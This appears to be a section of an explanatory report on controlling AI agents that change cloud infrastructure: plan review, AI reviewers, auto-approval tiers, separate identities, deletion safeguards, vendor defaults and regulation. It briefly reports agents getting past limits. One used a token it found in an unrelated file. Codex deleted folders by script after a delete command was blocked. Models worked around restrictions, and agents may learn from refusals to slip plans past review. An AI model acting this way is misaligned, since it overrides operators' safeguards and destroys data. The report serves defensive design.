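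Ready-made rules still flag problems that Terraform's own checks don't. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, 77.8% of the configurations by an older open model, WizardCoder 33B, passed Terraform's validation, but none passed Checkov, a common security scanner. The result also depends on which scanner's rules a team uses. More specific prompts raised the share of Claude's configurations that passed Checkov by 23.1 percentage points, and the share that passed another scanner, Trivy, by 89.6 points.

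### How well do AI models find faults?

A fixed rule can't check whether a change makes sense for the task. An AI model given the request "fix the encryption finding" and a plan that deletes the database may flag that nobody asked for the data to be deleted.

No published evaluation seems to have measured how often current models find faults in Terraform plans, or how often they raise false alarms. The closest is by Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*. They tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 430 scripts for Ansible and Puppet, which are tools for configuring servers. Human reviewers had found security weaknesses, such as passwords in plain text, in 341 of the scripts. The false-alarm figures below combine the separate results for the two tools:

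| Model | Instructions | Weaknesses found | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One general sentence | 42% | about 10% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | about 90% | about 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One general sentence | 51% | about 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Step by step | about 67% | about 18% |

The detailed instructions helped GPT-4o find many more problems, but about 40% of the additional finds were suspicious comments, such as notes to fix something later. That part of the gain wouldn't carry over to plans, which contain no comments. The model did badly on unnecessary administrator rights, which matter more for infrastructure than comments do. With the detailed instructions, it found one of the five cases in Ansible scripts, and 14 of its 15 alarms about such rights were false.

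The false-alarm figures also look better than they would in practice, because four-fifths of the scripts had a weakness. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4o raised 43 false alarms, or one for every ten scripts. At the same rate, the engineer's 200 plans a day would produce 20 false alarms. Even if the model caught both harmful plans she gets on an average day, only one alarm in 11 would be right. The alarms could still help her sort plans, because she could read the 22 flagged ones in just over an hour. Current models are much stronger and may do considerably better, but a team would have to test them on its own plans.

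An agent can also try again after a refusal. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts a harmful plan 10% of the time, and the agent rewords and resubmits the plan until it passes. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the plan has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five attempts. The plan should therefore go to a person after one or two refusals.

### Would the reviewer share the author's mistakes?

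A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful plans, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 10% do when they always miss the same plans.

Models from the same family have largely the same training, so they likely share some gaps. If the agent that edits the shop's configuration misses that AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, a reviewer based on the same model may miss it too and also treat the edit as a security improvement.

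A reviewer model from another company may help less than one would hope. Firouzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's and Gemini's code answers to programming questions were 73% similar to each other but only 41% similar to the answer the human questioner had accepted. The comparison measured wording, and two similar scripts needn't contain the same error. *TerraProbe* examined 14 repairs of real-world configurations from each of three companies' models, and 8 to 10 of each 14 satisfied the scanner but left the fault in place. This evidence is weak because the samples are small and nine of one model's ten such repairs involved the same check.

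Some evidence points the other way. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o found 24 of the 27 Ansible scripts that used unencrypted web connections, while Gemini found none. Together, the two would have missed fewer faults than Gemini alone. Neither study tested whether models are worse at reviewing work by their own model family, so this remains a plausible but unmeasured concern for infrastructure code.

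The author's explanation of a change can pass a mistake on to any reviewer. If the author writes that the change "turns on encryption" when it doesn't, the reviewer starts from the same misunderstanding. The most direct evidence is that Anthropic's automated check caught less when it could also read the agent's messages and tool output.

The material an AI reviewer reads may matter as much as the choice of model. Terraform's plug-in puts the words "forces replacement" in the plan regardless of what whoever wrote the change believed. ThothCTL, an open-source tool for managing infrastructure code, shows the risk of leaving the plan out. According to ThothCTL's *AI Agent for IaC Security*, its AI reviewers work mainly from the configuration files and the findings of security scanners. An unencrypted database is grounds for automatic rejection, and the tool's built-in repairs include turning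 encryption on. An agent that followed this advice would make the edit that deletes the shop's orders, and a reviewer that never saw the plan would have little reason to object.

### The case for tiers

Most proposals combine these methods to automatically accept some plans, reject others, and send the rest to a person. In ThothCTL, an AI model gives each change a risk score from 0 to 100. The tool approves a change if the score is at most 20 and the model is at least 90% confident, and rejects it if the score is at least 85 and the model is at least 85% confident. Otherwise, it asks for changes. These automatic decisions are off by default. HashiCorp recommends a more cautious approach for agents: failing a mandatory rule stops the run, failing an advisory rule produces a warning, and a plan that passes still needs approval.

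Supporters of automatic acceptance can argue that, without it, people seldom review everything carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers accepted a dangerous command, and some of the FCA's change boards never rejected anything. If a person has to approve every new label on a test server, she has less attention left for the plan that deletes a database. Automatic acceptance also shortens the wait before a plan is applied, so the plan is less likely to go stale. And a team can read a rule, run it on last year's plans, and correct it after a mistake, which is much harder to do with a tired reviewer's habits. ITIL's pre-approved standard changes rest on the same reasoning.

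### The objection that the unreviewed tier grows

Critics reply that a tier of automatically approved changes won't stay small, even if it starts with only labels on test servers. People notice the delay when a plan waits for a person, while the harm from a rule that accepts too much is rare and may appear months later. Widening the rule saves time immediately, and if nothing goes wrong, teams have an argument for widening it again, although nobody has looked at the accepted plans. Agents add to the pressure because they can learn from refusals which changes pass and shape their work accordingly.

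The number of plans the tier accepts can also grow without any change to the rule. Suppose it accepts 100 plans a day and 0.2% of them are harmful, which is one harmful plan in a five-day week. If the agents then submit ten times as many plans of this kind, ten harmful ones get through each week. The engineer's own queue stays the same length, so she has no reason to notice.

Some evidence supports this worry. Many Claude Code users allow some commands in advance, and Faros found more merges without review as teams used more AI. Neither finding shows that the additional unreviewed changes did more harm than tired reviewers would have let through, but the objection is mainly that the organisation would not find out if they did.

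A team can put a rough upper limit on the share of automatically accepted plans that are harmful by checking a random sample. Suppose an engineer reads ten of these plans each working day and finds nothing harmful in 60 days. If 0.5% of accepted plans were harmful, the chance of finding none in those 600 would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true share is probably lower. But at 100 accepted plans a day, a share just under 0.5% would still mean about one harmful plan every two days. Showing that automatic acceptance is safe enough for changes that could destroy data would take years of sampling at this pace.

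A daily limit also helps. ThothCTL approves at most 50 changes a day per repository by default, so someone has to decide to allow more. The most reliable limit, though, is on what an accepted plan could do. If the automatic tier contains only changes in a separate test account, or changes the team has practised undoing, a harmful plan leads to some repair work and the tier can grow without putting customers' data at risk. A low risk score from an AI model can't replace this limit, because the scores are most misleading for plans the model misinterprets.

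For the same reason, it is safer to let AI reviewers raise extra objections than to let them approve changes. A false approval puts the change into production, whereas the engineer can dismiss a false objection in a few minutes. Limiting them to objections saves her less time than full automation would, since a person still has to approve every production change that no fixed rule covers. A team that wants to save more time can move changes into the automatic tier one kind at a time, and ask someone who isn't waiting for those changes to make each decision.

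## How can the plan be made the only route to production?

When a reviewer at the online shop rejects an agent's plan to replace the database, the rejection protects the database only if the agent has no other way to delete it. The agent at PocketOS had another way, because it found an access token in an unrelated file. A team that wants every change to go through a plan therefore has to decide which identities (accounts and roles) can change production, and keep the agent from using them.

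### Separating the agent from the apply

HashiCorp recommends that agents prepare changes under one identity and that the pipeline carries them out under another. For the shop, with its files on GitHub and its servers in AWS, this could work as follows:

1. The agent has its own GitHub account. It can push to feature branches (working copies of the files) and open pull requests, but it can't merge into the protected branch that describes production.
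2. In AWS, the agent can read settings in the production account but not change them. It can change anything in a separate test account.
3. After a person merges the pull request, the pipeline computes a plan from the protected branch and saves it where the agent can't overwrite it.
4. Someone who didn't instruct the agent approves the saved plan.
5. The pipeline's apply job requests credentials for the apply identity, the only one that can routinely change production. AWS issues credentials that expire within an hour.
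6. The job applies the saved plan.

On HashiCorp's hosted service, each run gets its own short-lived cloud credentials, which the service revokes when the run ends. The agent never holds these credentials. HashiCorp also suggests giving each project its own cloud account, so that an agent limited to one project can't create anything in another project's account.

AWS has to know which jobs may use the apply identity. GitHub gives each job a signed token that describes where the job came from, and AWS compares it with a condition such as this one, slightly simplified:

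```
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:online-shop/infra:environment:production"
}
```

This admits only jobs in the `production` GitHub environment, which the team can set up to require a reviewer's approval before any job starts. If the team used a pattern ending in `infra:*`, jobs from any branch would qualify. The agent could then push a branch with an edited pipeline file and get the apply identity without a review.

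AWS checks the identity behind a request, but not whether the request belongs to an approved plan. Anyone who can edit the apply job or replace the saved plan can therefore change production, so the pipeline's files need at least as much protection as the infrastructure files.

Read-only access can also open a second route to production. Terraform's state file may contain the database password in plain text, and anyone with that password and a network connection to the database can delete every order without any AWS permission. The agent's read access should therefore exclude the state file and stored passwords. If the pipeline also plans each pull request before the merge, it should use similarly limited credentials, because planning can run code that the agent wrote. The state file should be kept in storage that the pipeline controls. Grigorev writes on alexeyondata that he has since moved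 his production state file from his old laptop to AWS's online storage.

The hardest part is probably restricting engineers' own access. An agent on an engineer's laptop can often use whatever she is logged in to. According to Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model*, the company's agent, Neo, inherits the cloud tools, environment variables and Kubernetes credentials on a machine when someone starts it there from the command line. The arrangement therefore works only if people give up their permanent write access to production too.

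A team can test the result by having someone use each of the agent's credentials to add a label to a production server. AWS should refuse every attempt. If one succeeds, the team has found a route to production that bypasses the plan, and the test has only added a harmless label.

### Why instructions and command filters are weaker

Telling the agent to leave production alone or blocking dangerous commands is much less work, but both can fail. Instructions failed at PocketOS and Replit. A command filter is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it catches only the forms of a command that someone anticipated. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which someone had blocked the command for deleting folders, and the coding agent Codex deleted them with a Python script instead. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Anthropic's October 2026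 report that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

An agent can do this without having a harmful goal. It treats a blocked command as an error, and coding agents are useful largely because they find ways past errors.

If the agent lacks permission to delete the database, AWS refuses every request to do so, whether it comes from Terraform, a Python script or the web console. The team has to withhold one permission instead of anticipating every command that could use it.

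People also make mistakes with permissions. Amazon said that the engineer using Kiro had broader permissions than expected, and a team may not discover such a mistake until an agent uses the extra permissions. Command filters are still worth using to guard against accidents, since they take almost no effort, but they shouldn't be the only protection for anything the team can't restore.

### Barriers that hold after a bad approval

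If a reviewer approves the plan that replaces the shop's database, separate identities don't help, because the pipeline is meant to apply approved plans. Protection then has to come from the cloud provider or a copy of the data.

With deletion protection on, AWS refuses to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. Terraform's apply would fail at the deletion, before creating the new database, and the orders would survive. Grigorev now uses both deletion protection, which AWS enforces on every request, and Terraform's own `prevent_destroy`, which works only on plans that Terraform computes.

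Deletion protection is itself a setting in the configuration, so an agent could turn it off in one plan and replace the database in the next. To prevent this, the shop can deny the apply identity the permission to delete databases and their backups:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
    "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
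}
```

In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission that another rule grants. The apply identity must not be able to edit this rule, and the list of denied actions must be complete. If the shop used Aurora, another of AWS's database services, it would also have to deny `rds:DeleteDBCluster`. The rule blocks deletion of the whole database, but someone with the password could still delete the orders inside it.

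Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key, since nobody can read the encrypted data without it. But the delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time. Customers would notice within minutes if the order database disappeared, but an accountant who opens an archive once every 90 days has only about a 2% chance of opening it in a given 48-hour window.

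Backups protect against the widest range of errors, as long as the same mistake can't delete them too. Grigorev's nightly job exports the latest backup as files that don't depend on the database or Terraform. But he kept everything in one AWS account, so an identity with full access to it could presumably delete those files too. Copies in a second account, locked so that nobody can delete them before a set date, would survive that. With nightly copies, the shop would still lose up to a day's orders, or half a day's on average.

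All of these measures take time or money, which matters more to a small team:

| Measure | Main cost to a small team |
|---|---|
| Separate account for production | Duplicate networks, logins and bills |
| Applies only through the pipeline | Maintaining the pipeline, and waiting for a second person even for small changes |
| Deletion protection | An extra step for every intended deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Paying for unwanted resources a little longer, and sometimes being unable to reuse their names |
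| Independent backups | Storage, and the time to test that they can be restored |
| Locked backups | Being unable to remove a copy early, even if it contains data that the team should delete |

Grigorev chose deletion protection and independent backups, without a second account or an approval pipeline. That seems right for someone who works alone, because both protections are cheap and protect what he can't rebuild. A team with several engineers and paying customers has less reason to stop at those two.

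### Emergency access

A strict pipeline can block repairs as well as harmful changes. If a bad firewall rule takes down the shop's checkout page while GitHub is also down, nobody can merge the correction. Facebook's engineers had to travel to their data centres when they lost remote access. Even when the pipeline works, an hour's wait for a reviewer may do more harm than the review is likely to prevent.

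The shop therefore needs an emergency identity that people can use and agents can't. Its login should require a physical security key and shouldn't depend on GitHub or on the shop's own servers. Access should expire after a short time, such as an hour. It should let an engineer restart servers and change firewall rules but not delete databases, backups or the audit log. AWS can send the log to a separate account that the emergency identity can't access, and an alert can go to a second person as soon as someone uses the emergency login.

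Changes made during the access period remain after the access expires. If the on-call engineer logs in at 2:10 a.m. and opens port 22, the port stays open after her access ends at 3:10. The next working day, a colleague should go through the audit log and decide which of her changes to add to the configuration files and which to reverse. The log is a better starting point than the drift report, which can omit changes she made.

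The team should also count how often people use this access. Once a quarter is probably fine, but several times a week suggests that the normal route is too slow and that people are declaring emergencies to avoid it, as AXELOS warned about change boards. If nobody ever uses an emergency login, the key may have been lost or its owner may have left the company, which occasional practice would reveal.

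An agent can still help in an emergency by diagnosing the fault and preparing commands for a person to run. The team can also let it perform one easily repeated action without asking, such as restarting a web server. Some commercial incident agents have much broader access.

### What four products allow by default

The defaults matter because many customers will never change them. As of late 2026, four widely promoted products differ in whether their agents can apply changes, whose permissions the agents use and who approves the changes. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* observes that HashiCorp and Pulumi treat their own infrastructure tools as the boundary for agents. The incident agents from AWS and Microsoft bypass such tools.

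HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, lets customers connect agents of their choice. By default, these agents can't apply a run, and each run waits for someone with permission to apply it. An agent has the permissions of its access token, and HashiCorp recommends using a token that belongs to a dedicated team and covers a single project. Customers can weaken all of these restrictions, and HashiCorp concedes that its controls are "only as strong as the boundaries teams configure".

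Neo has no identity of its own and uses the permissions of whoever starts a task. According to Pulumi's *Tasks*, its default is "Review mode", where it asks before running a preview, applying a change or opening a pull request. In "Balanced mode" it asks only before applying a change, and in "Auto mode" it never asks. The user who started the task gives the approval, so Neo's own prompts don't involve a second person. Users can also choose a more permissive mode than their organisation's default.

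Scheduled Neo tasks, by contrast, default to automatic approval and read-only permissions. Pulumi's *Automations* explains that any changes arrive as pull requests, which go through the customer's usual review. In its announcement of read-only mode, Pulumi says customers can trust that the output will be "a pull request, not a production change". According to the permissions page, however, read-only mode blocks changes in Pulumi's own service but only instructs Neo not to modify anything in the customer's cloud accounts. If the user can open credentials that allow changes in AWS, so can Neo. Pulumi advises customers to use permissions, rather than approval prompts, to limit what Neo can change.

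On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions" to its DevOps Agent (called Ops Agent in the newest entries of AWS's *Document history*). These are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, directed actions that change resources are off by default. To turn them on, a customer has to register a role for the agent and enable a setting. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature and quotes AWS's guide to it. An operator has to approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. This ties the credentials to the approval more closely than the shop's pipeline does, where the apply identity could make changes that aren't in the plan.

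The agent also refuses to delete resources, even if the operator approves, and tells the operator to delete them with their own credentials. AWS's list of supported actions omits other operations too. In Takayama's test, the agent couldn't restore a deleted firewall rule, but it repaired a network route after approval. These limits matter because the policy for the ready-made role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows nearly everything except managing identities and accounts. Customers can write a narrower policy.

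Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's equivalent, has its own identity. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access. A "Reader" agent must ask an administrator to lend it their permissions before it makes a change, while a "Privileged" agent can use its own. Even a Reader agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription (an Azure billing account and the resources in it), so it can turn off an alarm that people rely on.

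The agent's general default is to ask for approval, which only its administrators can give. But the June 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. In that mode, a Privileged agent would change production without asking, although Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks and then switching to autonomous mode for the fixes that people consistently approve, which can enlarge the unreviewed tier.

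| Product | Can the agent apply changes by default? | Under whose permissions? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP Terraform | No | Its access token's; each run can get separate cloud credentials | Someone with permission to apply the run |
| Pulumi Neo | Yes, after approval; scheduled tasks propose changes instead | Those of the user who started or scheduled the task | The same user, or nobody in Auto mode |
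| AWS DevOps Agent | No | A role that the customer registers, narrowed to each approved operation | An operator, for every change |
| Azure SRE Agent | Yes, at the Privileged level | Its own, or an administrator's if it lacks permission | An administrator in review mode, nobody in autonomous mode |

AWS's incident agent has more restrictive defaults than Azure's, which need more attention from a new customer. The market is also moving away from approving each change. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which enforces rules that customers set for their agents. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), it is meant to let agents act without waiting for a person. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents, which would make their requests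 easier to limit and find in a log.

### What the rules require

Most rules on changing production systems apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change. US federal agencies must follow NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for most of their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. For systems whose failure would do at least moderate harm, control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, approve or reject it, and keep a record.

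For the systems with the greatest potential for harm, an addition to CM-3 requires automated mechanisms that prohibit changes until the designated approvals arrive. A pipeline that withholds the apply credentials until then could meet this requirement, but a written rule telling agents to wait would not. Another control, CM-5, requires agencies to enforce restrictions on who can change a system, at every risk level. CM-3 doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change, so an agency could argue that a policy check is enough for routine ones.

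The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (unrelated to the DORA research programme) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their IT systems in a controlled way. A more detailed regulation from 2024 requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. A bank would have trouble meeting this requirement if the engineer who tells an agent what to change also approves its plan, so Neo's default review mode wouldn't be enough by itself.

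The same regulation allows emergency changes, but firms must have safeguards for them and must document, reassess and approve the changes afterwards. The Act also requires a firm that restores backup data on its own systems to use systems physically and logically separate from the original one. A copy that disappears with the database could not be used for such a restore.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and most infrastructure agents are probably not high-risk. The closest high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include large cloud services and data centres. The Act's introduction gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that manages such a system could qualify, but one that resizes an online shop's servers would not. Maintaining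 the servers of a high-risk system, such as a bank's credit-scoring model, doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

Article 14 was due to apply to this category from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European bank's duty to control what an agent changes comes mainly from the financial rules, and an ordinary online shop has no comparable duty under either act.
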